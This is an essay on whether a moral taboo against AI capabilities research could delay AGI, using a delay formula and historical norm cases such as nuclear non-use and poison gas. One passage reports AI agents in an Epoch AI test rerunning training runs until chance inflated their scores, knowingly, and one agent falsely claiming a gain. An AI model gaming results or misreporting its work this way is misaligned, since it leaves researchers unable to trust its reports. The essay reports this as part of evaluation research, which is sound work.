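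Some of the progress attributed to algorithms may also be due to compute, since, as Scher noted, the benefit of several major innovations changes with scale. If an idea helps only in large training runs, a company without the chips can't benefit from it. Progress would then depend more on compute than the yearly averages suggest, but c would not include much of that dependence, because the chips also add little without the idea.

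### When machines do the research

So far "effort" has mostly meant people, but at the leading companies much of it now comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, collects the companies' published figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

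OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from OpenAI's staff getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

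OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their teammates or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's compute. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the sample as 101 research staff. The typical respondent evidently thought a team with 40% fewer people and the best agents would do as well as a full team without those agents. But three months is short enough that a team could spend it working through ideas its missing members had already had.

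People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named in GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some researchers who worked on the base model for GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

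*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, describes a direct test of whether agents can invent a training method on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new way of training a model after its base training. The benchmark was a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on that technique.

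Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers accounted for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have produced it by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the agent claimed it had. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. A person therefore had to check everything they reported. Two newer models still didn't match the human technique, even though they had probably learned about it in training. This was one test on one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

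AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader trial in which agents also struggled. They had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed directions that impressed the experts but dropped them within a day because of poor data. They finished with more than half their budget for running AI models unspent. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the agents' papers, but agents that abandon their best ideas so quickly clearly need someone to direct them.

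If agents need people to direct them, they can't simply replace researchers who quit. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A researcher who quits might leave several agents idle, which would slow progress by more than the formula suggests. But the colleagues who stay can take over some of those agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many agents one person can usefully direct, and the number is probably rising.

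We also can't answer this from the shares of code and tasks that agents complete. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reflect how far companies have actually automated their research. McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work but says it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

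Growth in machine effort would also make a taboo's effect wear off. At OpenAI, agents' work rose from half a working day per researcher per day in May to 5.7 working days in October. If the world's total research effort, human and machine, doubles every year, a taboo that removes half of it once sets effort back a year, and growth then continues at the same rate. AGI would therefore arrive at most about a year late, whatever the value of λ. For a longer delay, the taboo would also have to stop the growth.

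### The feedback loop

If AI systems could do all the research, better systems would produce still better ones, and it would no longer matter how many people abstained. Forethought uses a toy model to explain how this might lead to runaway progress even without more chips. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

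If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. If each doubling after that also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster. In the model, progress becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress slows.

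The dividing line is an r of 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. The central estimate for image recognition is above 1, and the one for chess is below it. Forethought thinks r is probably above 1 for AI software, but the range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, is consistent with either outcome. A fixed stock of chips would also limit how many experiments the AI researchers could run at once. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

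In 2025, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast for two years before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups put the chance at about a fifth if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The sample was tiny, and the 1.9-fold acceleration METR has since measured at Anthropic is already some way towards threefold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence behind its conclusions "had multiple plausible interpretations".

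### Researchers can leave, but their chips stay

When a researcher quits out of shame, her employer loses her talent but keeps the chips she was using and can give them to AI agents. The company can also move chips from serving customers to research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and other uses.

In Gan's scenario, half of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Under Gan's square-root relationship, moving all the customers' compute to capabilities research would make that research about 38% faster. With λ at 0.5, this would almost make up for a taboo that halved research effort, if agents could use the extra compute to replace the missing researchers. Evidence from Epoch AI suggests they can't yet do so for the most important ideas. Few companies could afford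 to give up their customers for long, either.

Replacing even some of the missing researchers with machines would shorten the delay. To prevent that, the taboo would also have to persuade the executives who allocate compute to research, and the cloud companies that rent it out, that capabilities research is shameful.

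## What would a taboo have to achieve to delay AGI by years?

A taboo slows only the divisible part of the remaining work, and it probably slows that part by less than the share of research effort it removes. Putting the two formulas together gives:

**time left = S + P / (c + (1 − c) × f^λ)**

Here S and P are the years of sequential and divisible work left, c is the compute share, f is the remaining research effort and λ is the returns to effort.

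Suppose AGI is six years away, with two years of sequential work and four of divisible work, and let c be 0.3 and λ be 0.5. These round numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. If a taboo takes hold tomorrow and leaves a tenth of the research effort, the divisible work runs at 52% of its present speed, so four years of it take 7.7 years. AGI is then 9.7 years away, a delay of 3.7 years.

The first row of the table gives this case alongside a weaker and a stronger taboo. Each later row changes one assumption. The two values of λ are the ends of the rough range that Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests.

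| Assumption | Delay if 50% of effort continues | Delay if 10% continues | Delay if 1% continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: S = 2, P = 4, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 years | 3.7 years | 6.8 years |
| All the work is divisible (S = 0, P = 6) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Most of it is sequential (S = 4, P = 2) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| λ = 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| λ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| No gain from compute (c = 0) | 1.7 | 8.6 | 36.0 |
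| Half of progress comes from compute (c = 0.5) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| AGI is two years away, with the same split | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Stopping half the world's AI research would be an extraordinary social change, but in the illustration it delays AGI by only one year. Cutting the effort from 10% to 1% of its original level adds another 3.1 years, about three times the delay from stopping the first half. Because λ is below 1, the last few groups still working have an effect far out of proportion to their numbers, and they are presumably the people who care least about disgrace.

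The share of progress that comes from compute hardly affects the delay from a weak taboo, but it largely determines the delay from a strong one. If 1% of research effort remains, the delay is 3.3 years if half of progress comes from compute and 36 years if none does. The formula may understate the delay from a very strong taboo, since the gains from compute might not continue with hardly any researchers left.

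### Starting late

These delays are for a taboo that forms instantly. If it takes three years to form and researchers finish half of each kind of work in that time, the taboo can slow only the remaining two years of divisible work, and the delay in the 10% case falls from 3.7 years to 1.8. The delay would be 2.8 years if researchers did the sequential work first, and 0.9 years if they did the divisible work first.

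Turning the formula around gives the share of research effort that has to stop for a particular delay, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Delay wanted | Taboo takes hold now | Taboo takes hold in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% must stop | 73% must stop |
| 2 years | 73% | 92% |
| 5 years | 96% | Impossible |
| 10 years | Impossible | Impossible |

There is a limit to how long a taboo could delay AGI, because compute alone keeps the divisible work going at 30% of today's speed. Stopping all research effort tomorrow would delay AGI by 9.3 years, and stopping it in three years would delay AGI by 4.7 years.

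### Machines and chips

If AI systems do half of the research and a taboo persuades 90% of the human researchers to stop, the AI systems still supply 50% of the original effort and the remaining people 5%. That makes f 0.55 and the delay about 0.9 years. Even if all the human researchers quit, the delay would be only 1.0 years, so persuading people to stop couldn't by itself delay AGI by two years.

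This is too pessimistic for today, because agents still rely on people for the important ideas and often for instructions. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. If the whole field were like Anthropic, and the agents could carry on without the people who left, the delay would be 1.7 years. But the share of the work done by machines is growing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a June report in which Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design, train and improve its own successors within two years. A taboo that took three years to form could therefore arrive after machines had taken over much of the work. If machines did half the work by then, and nine tenths of the people stopped, the delay would be about five months.

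So people would have to find setting agents to work on capabilities research as disgraceful as doing it themselves. They would also have to object to the growth in compute. If a tenth of the effort continues, halving the gains from compute raises the delay from 3.7 years to 6.8. Cutting the remaining effort from 10% to 1% would add as much delay, but halving the gains from compute may be easier, since a data centre is harder to hide than a researcher with an idea.

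### Lasting long enough

In the 10% case, people have to obey the taboo for all 9.7 years to delay AGI by 3.7 years. Each year of obedience delays AGI by about four and a half months. If the taboo collapsed after three years and research returned to its old speed, AGI would arrive 1.1 years late, or sooner if researchers could then draw on chips and ideas that had gone unused during the taboo.

Growth in compute also makes restraint more fragile over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both pause while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need twelve months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need less than six, although the gap in ability hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring.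 In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. These dates depend on what Gan assumes each country would gain or lose, but the mechanism applies equally to a taboo, because someone who broke it in its fifth year would have far more compute than someone who broke it in its first.

In the illustration, a taboo would delay AGI by nearly four years only if it started almost immediately, stopped nine tenths of all research effort, human and machine, and lasted close to a decade. If campaigners could also slow the growth in compute, the taboo could start a little later, stop somewhat less research or end a little sooner and still achieve the same delay.

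### Would the loss of a few thousand specialists buy decades?

Some people in online debates about AI risk think a long delay is realistic because so few people work on frontier AI. Scher and his colleagues counted only about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. The argument is that if these people quit, nobody would build AGI for decades. On this view, frontier AI, like the Manhattan Project, needs money, talent and leaders who believe in the goal, all in one place, and outsiders who lack any one of these would fail. One proposal would close the AI companies, pay researchers to leave the field and forbid the teaching of machine learning in the United States, Europe and East Asia. Its author expected this to delay AGI by "many decades" even if enforcement was imperfect, because few young people would train for a career that would get them punished instead of praised.

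Critics reply that inventions rarely depend on particular people. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office first with the telephone, but others were close behind. On this view, modern AI became possible when chips became powerful enough, and as long as factories keep making chips, somebody will use them to develop AI.

The illustration gives the claim little support. If the 5,000 specialists contribute 90% of the world's useful effort and all of them stop, AGI comes 3.7 years late. If they contribute 99%, it comes 6.8 years late. A delay of decades requires either that almost no progress comes from compute alone or that AGI was already far off. With the same split of work but AGI 24 years away (roughly the expert panel's median), losing 90% of the effort adds about 15 years and losing 99% adds 27. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 therefore needs much stronger assumptions than someone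 who expects it in 2050 to believe that losing the specialists would delay it by decades.

The 5,000 would also leave behind well-paid jobs and idle chips, which could attract replacements from among the tens of thousands of people who attend the leading AI conferences. If newcomers brought the effort back up to 30% of its old level, the delay would halve to 1.9 years. To prevent this, a taboo would have to deter potential replacements as well as the specialists.

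The specialists may still matter more than the formula implies, because other researchers copy them. In Gan's model, the country that is behind initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the other country has fewer new ideas to copy as it closes the gap, so a country that started six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guesses, and nobody has measured it directly. If it is roughly right, the departure of the leading researchers would also slow many researchers who had never heard of the taboo, but only those still behind the leaders.

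In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith estimates how long a rival with far less compute would take to catch up with a leader that stopped. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity. He starts from an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

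He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause that reduces research and access to compute, though automated research could offset this. If losing nine tenths of the effort cut the rate of improvement to 32% of its previous level, as it does when λ is 0.5, the two projects would need about seven and 14 years just to match a model that already existed. They would still have the remaining work on AGI to do. On these numbers, a delay of decades is possible only if nearly all the specialists leave, few people replace them, machines don't take over their work and the rivals continue to have few chips.

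### How much delay is enough?

What a taboo would have to achieve depends on what people want the time for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that slower gains in capability could give safety researchers an extra year or two. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether that would be enough if a regulator capped the chance of catastrophe at close to 1% a month. In his scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's compute, they could halve it every 2.9 months and finish in about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, they would need almost three years.

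Development at full speed takes 18 months in Gan's scenario, so a one-year delay would extend it to 30 months. That is enough in the first case but too short if safety research is half as productive. Nobody has measured its productivity in these terms, so we can't tell from the scenario which case holds. A delay also differs from 17 months in which safety researchers have all the chips, because companies under a taboo might use the spare compute to serve customers.

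Waiting also has drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. But by the same calculation, the threshold would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

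When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay is usually between a few months and several years. It is longest when the initial danger is high and researchers reduce it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if they reduce it quickly. If they barely reduce it, waiting adds little safety, and people die in the meantime.

Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight than Bostrom does, but he also favours a delay of years over one of decades. He puts an average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, which is lower than Bostrom's figure, and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Further delay is then worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

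A taboo might also cause the delay at the wrong time. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have an AGI system to study, so he often prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause before releasing it widely. Grace lists a similar argument in her essay on slowing AI. A taboo would mostly slow the approach to AGI, and if it takes years to form, campaigners couldn't create one at the last moment. But Bostrom's preferred timing is only useful if somebody is able to pause at the end. Defenders of a taboo can reply that companies in a race may not do so, and that the public will find it easier to insist on a pause if it already disapproves of the work.

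Building institutions would take longer. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to give the world time to get ready and to spread power across more companies and countries. It relies on inspected data centres and published research, with a five-year pause once AI matches top human experts. In the illustration above, no loss of research effort could delay AGI by ten years unless the gains from compute also fell. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence.

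Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an even longer delay. They doubt that anyone alive today is smart enough to make superintelligence safe, and they would use the time to raise human intelligence until someone is. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, since researchers would have to develop the techniques and the enhanced people would then have to do the safety work.

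Other people want AGI never to be built, but the formula gives a finite date for it whenever S and P are finite and any effort continues. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why even a little research could be enough to get there. If algorithms became so efficient that ordinary consumer hardware could train a dangerous model, preventing superintelligence would take far more intrusive measures, and those measures would fail sooner. Carlsmith thinks never building AGI would be a serious mistake, and that restraint will in practice be too imperfect to prevent it forever anyway.

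### Deciding when to stop

Anyone who wants to delay AGI but not refuse it permanently needs a way to end the delay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, none of which specifies a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could lapse. They mainly set out how a country may leave early, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences.

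Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax a limit on the compute used in training. A fixed term is easy to check, but its end is little evidence that AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without accidents is weak evidence about systems that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety would be the most accurate test, but experts don't agree on what would count. Finke mentions formal proofs that a system meets its safety requirements, tests in which well-paid attackers fail to make it misbehave, and a full account of the concepts behind its outputs. He doesn't think any one would be sufficient by itself.

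He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The model is the ozone convention, which committed countries to study the problem before they agreed on cuts, but the AI limit would apply from the first day.

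Nobody can formally vote to lift a taboo. Scientists might conclude that a particular kind of capabilities research had become safe while their neighbours and funders still found it repulsive. Campaigners could try to make the norm conditional from the beginning, so that people condemned the research only until an independent body judged it safe to continue. The *Statement on Superintelligence* already sets conditions of this kind. But companies would then have a reason to argue every year that they had met the conditions, and people would find it hard to treat the research as unthinkable while a committee was discussing when to allow it.

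## How do taboos form, and how long do they take?

A taboo that takes fifteen years to form would delay AGI far less than one that takes three. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in how norms spread between countries. First, campaigners try to persuade governments that something widely accepted is wrong. If they win over enough governments, the norm "cascades" and other countries adopt it quickly, often without much pressure from their own citizens. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it, just as hardly anyone today debates whether slavery is useful.

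Their main example is women's suffrage. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

During the first stage, campaigners need an organisation to work from and a new way of describing the problem. Writing the norm into international rules usually helps, because governments then know what counts as a violation and can coordinate their response. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of countries have adopted the norm. In May 1997, about 60 countries, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December 124 had signed the treaty.

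Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink couldn't explain why a norm's tipping point should come at about a third of countries, and they thought it also mattered which countries joined. Some are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. The land-mine ban spread without the United States. Margarita Petrova, who studied that treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off. But a country that gives up land mines protects its own farmers whatever the United States does. It gets much less protection from giving up AI research if the United States and China continue.

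Once a cascade has begun, governments join because they want to look legitimate, fit in with similar countries or be well thought of. In the last stage, habit and professional training do much to entrench the taboo. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above all else. Computer science departments could in principle teach students to regard some research as shameful, but their faculty would first have to believe it.

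Many norms never reach the second stage, and historians write fewer books about those. The cases below are successes, so they probably make taboos look easier to create than they are.

### The bomb, 1945 to 1978

In August 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of the bombing already under way. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 80,000 immediately. About 86% of Americans polled soon after the war approved of the atomic bombings. According to Tannenwald, the only early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

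President Truman was less comfortable with the atomic bomb than he appeared. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of what the bomb had done and halted further atomic attacks. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction", which made it harder to describe them as ordinary explosives.

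The public paid little attention until the early 1950s. Then American and Soviet nuclear tests scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and by 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. A protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

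Their government fought this change. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration planned to treat small nuclear weapons like any other munitions, sent many of them to Europe and withheld information about radiation from the public. The effort failed, and in 1958 Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere.

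Tannenwald thinks the taboo on using nuclear weapons had largely prevailed by the beginning of the 1960s, about fifteen years after Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then frightened both superpowers into formally agreeing to more restraint. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons, in Latin America, and in 1978 the nuclear powers gave assurances to countries without the bomb. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger didn't necessarily share the taboo, but they knew other people's belief in it limited what they could do in Vietnam.

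Protesters, the United Nations and countries without the bomb did much to build the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped because it wanted to discredit American weapons while building its own. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack also set a precedent for the next. Tannenwald adds two causes that are less encouraging for AI's critics. The first is that nuclear weapons were hard to build, so they spread slowly and the taboo had time to develop. A better way of training AI models can spread in an afternoon once published. The second is luck. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she writes, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

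### Did the taboo do the work?

Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation for the absence of nuclear war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks "tradition of nonuse" is a better name than "taboo", because prudence explains the restraint better than morality does. Leaders worry, for instance, that using a bomb would encourage others to do the same. Tannenwald replies that leaders described a moral obligation. They also held back against enemies with no nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did throughout its war in Afghanistan. Worry about precedent could explain that too, so the history doesn't settle the argument.

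In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90%, 70% or 45%. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, rising to about half when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. People who objected to the nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that might later lead to American or allied deaths.

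Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then gave Americans a choice similar to Truman's. In the scenario, as described in War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order an invasion that would probably kill another 20,000 troops, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% supported the strike at 100,000 deaths and almost 60% supported it at 2 million, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017).

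Americans are much more uncomfortable with the real bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. War on the Rocks reports that in 2015, only 28.5% supported Truman's decision to drop both bombs, while 31.6% would have preferred a demonstration and 14.4% opposed any use. Apparently many people can disapprove of an old attack yet approve of a similar one that would save their own side's soldiers.

In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments used fictitious scenarios with no real political stakes. They based theirs on Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign. Sagan and Valentino have since tried to make their work more realistic by presenting competing hawkish and dovish arguments, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. A separate series of experiments has used variations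 of the Iran scenario since 2019. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) concludes from that series that we shouldn't assume leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

Presidents may feel bound by a taboo that the public would drop, so these survey results may not predict what presidents would do. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about polls on AI. Someone who tells a pollster that capabilities research is wrong may change their mind on hearing that it could cure their daughter's cancer, or that China is about to reach AGI first.

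### Poison gas

The history of the chemical weapons taboo starts in 1899, when governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to fire shells designed only to spread poisonous gas. No army had yet used such shells in war. Richard Price, the political scientist who wrote the best-known history of the taboo, argues that the agreement mattered because it drew on an old contempt for poison as a dishonourable way to kill, and because it put gas in a separate category before any army depended on it.

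But the agreement didn't hold. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which its lawyers could argue were not shells, and its enemies soon used gas as well. After gas had killed tens of thousands of people, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Tannenwald notes that this was the first time a weapon used successfully in one war had gone unused in the next. Fear of retaliation is a rival explanation here too, and many officers found gas awkward to use.

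Countries broke the norm against chemical weapons when their victims couldn't retaliate with gas. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Price finds that Europeans thought of the norm partly as a rule between "civilised" nations, which gave everyone else weaker protection. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988, and faced little punishment at the time. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, denied it, and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks under threat of American air strikes. Chlorine attacks in Syria followed.

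Finnemore and Sikkink would see the denial as evidence that the norm survived, because a government that felt no pressure from it would have no need to excuse itself. A gas taboo can survive an attack and go on preventing others, but a single violation might be enough to defeat a taboo meant to keep AGI from being built.

The table compares how long four norms took to win broad acceptance.

| Norm | Start | Broad acceptance | Years |
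|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | 1848, meeting at Seneca Falls | 1930, about a third of countries | 82 |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | 1945, Hiroshima | About 1960, the taboo prevails in American policy | 15 |
| No gas in war | 1915, Ypres | 1925, Geneva Protocol | 10 |
| No anti-personnel mines | 1992, international campaign begins | 1997, treaty | 5 |

The choice of dates makes a large difference. The gas norm took 26 years, counting from The Hague. If the campaign against capabilities research began with Grace's 2022 essay and moved as fast as the nuclear campaign, it would succeed around 2037. That is 13 years before the expert panel's median date for AGI, but far too late if AGI arrives before 2030. At the pace of the land-mine norm, the campaign would succeed around 2027, which might be soon enough even then. But most of the countries that signed the land-mine treaty could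 give up mines without losing much.

### How many people does it take?

A taboo within a research field requires individuals to change, and one experiment offers a small group of campaigners some hope. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each gave it a name. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

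The experimenters then added accomplices who always used the same new name. In five groups, accomplices made up at most 21% of the players, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, accomplices made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of trials, a single extra accomplice was enough to make most of the ordinary players switch.

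A quarter of players can change the name the others use because players judge what is normal from a few recent partners. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, each player remembers about twelve partners. If a quarter of partners use the new name, about 5% of players will by chance have heard it from at least six of their last twelve. Some of them switch, which makes the new name more common, so more players switch. With a smaller minority, too few players hear the new name often enough to start this process.

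Campaigners can't easily tell how close they are to succeeding. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that at 24% "you don't see very much effect", and that discouraged groups often give up without knowing they had nearly succeeded.

A quarter of the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would be 1,250 people, but nothing suggests that this many would be enough. Centola and colleagues say 25% isn't a universal figure. People in the real world are attached to their habits, which could raise the threshold, although it rose only slightly in simulations with a bias towards the old name.

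A bigger difficulty is that nobody in the game cared what the face was called. Once enough partners had switched, each player made more money by switching too. But an AI researcher who stops gives up a large salary and work they enjoy, even if all their colleagues also stop. For a company, breaking the norm can become more attractive when others abstain, because it then has fewer rivals and cheaper chips. Nobody in the game was committed to the old name either, whereas some AI researchers are as committed to building AGI as their critics are to preventing it.

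Punishment could make a taboo more like the game. If every convert also refused to hire, fund or befriend those who carried on, those researchers would lose more with each new convert, until the loss might outweigh their salary. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a case closer to this one. Their participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the penalty for being out of step. A model based on that trade-off correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the groups. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it so high that groups stayed stuck with norms that harmed them. If researchers punish nonconformity as harshly, those who privately doubt their work may keep doing it to avoid the penalty for leaving first.

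### Geoffrey Miller's prediction

In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that a moral backlash would slow AI research more than regulation would. He thought a worldwide ban was probably impossible without moral disgust at the research, but fairly easy to pass and enforce with it, because people would report researchers as they report human traffickers. He was forecasting whether AGI would exist by 2043, and left open whether a backlash would be good.

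In his account, decades of films have already taught people to fear artificial minds, so a backlash needs only a trigger. He expected the first trigger to be unemployment, probably within five to twenty years. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would be educated, angry and free to organise. The second was sex, including deepfake pornography and robots made to look like children. The third was violence, such as assassinations by drone or terrorists hacking self-driving cars.

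Disgust would then spread to anyone connected with AI. Researchers would find it hard to get a date, rent a flat or stay on good terms with their parents, and most could move to well-paid work in games or cybersecurity. Investors would sell, and lawyers, banks and cloud providers would drop AI companies. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they were used to admiration, whereas people who study intelligence or sex differences have learned to live with decades of hostility.

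That comparison also weakens his argument. Research on human intelligence has continued despite the stigma, done by people who mind it less. If AI research went the same way, the more stubborn researchers would stay, and with λ below 1, even a small group could sustain a surprisingly large share of the pace.

Some readers who welcomed Miller's argument doubted the timing. One feared that people would not realise AI threatened everyone's jobs until shortly before it could take them, when workers would already have lost their power to resist. The same reader thought people were reluctant to complain about losing work to AI because it sounds like admitting they can't adapt. Miller wanted just enough stigma to pause the field for a few decades without anybody attacking researchers. The reader replied that nobody can control public anger so precisely.

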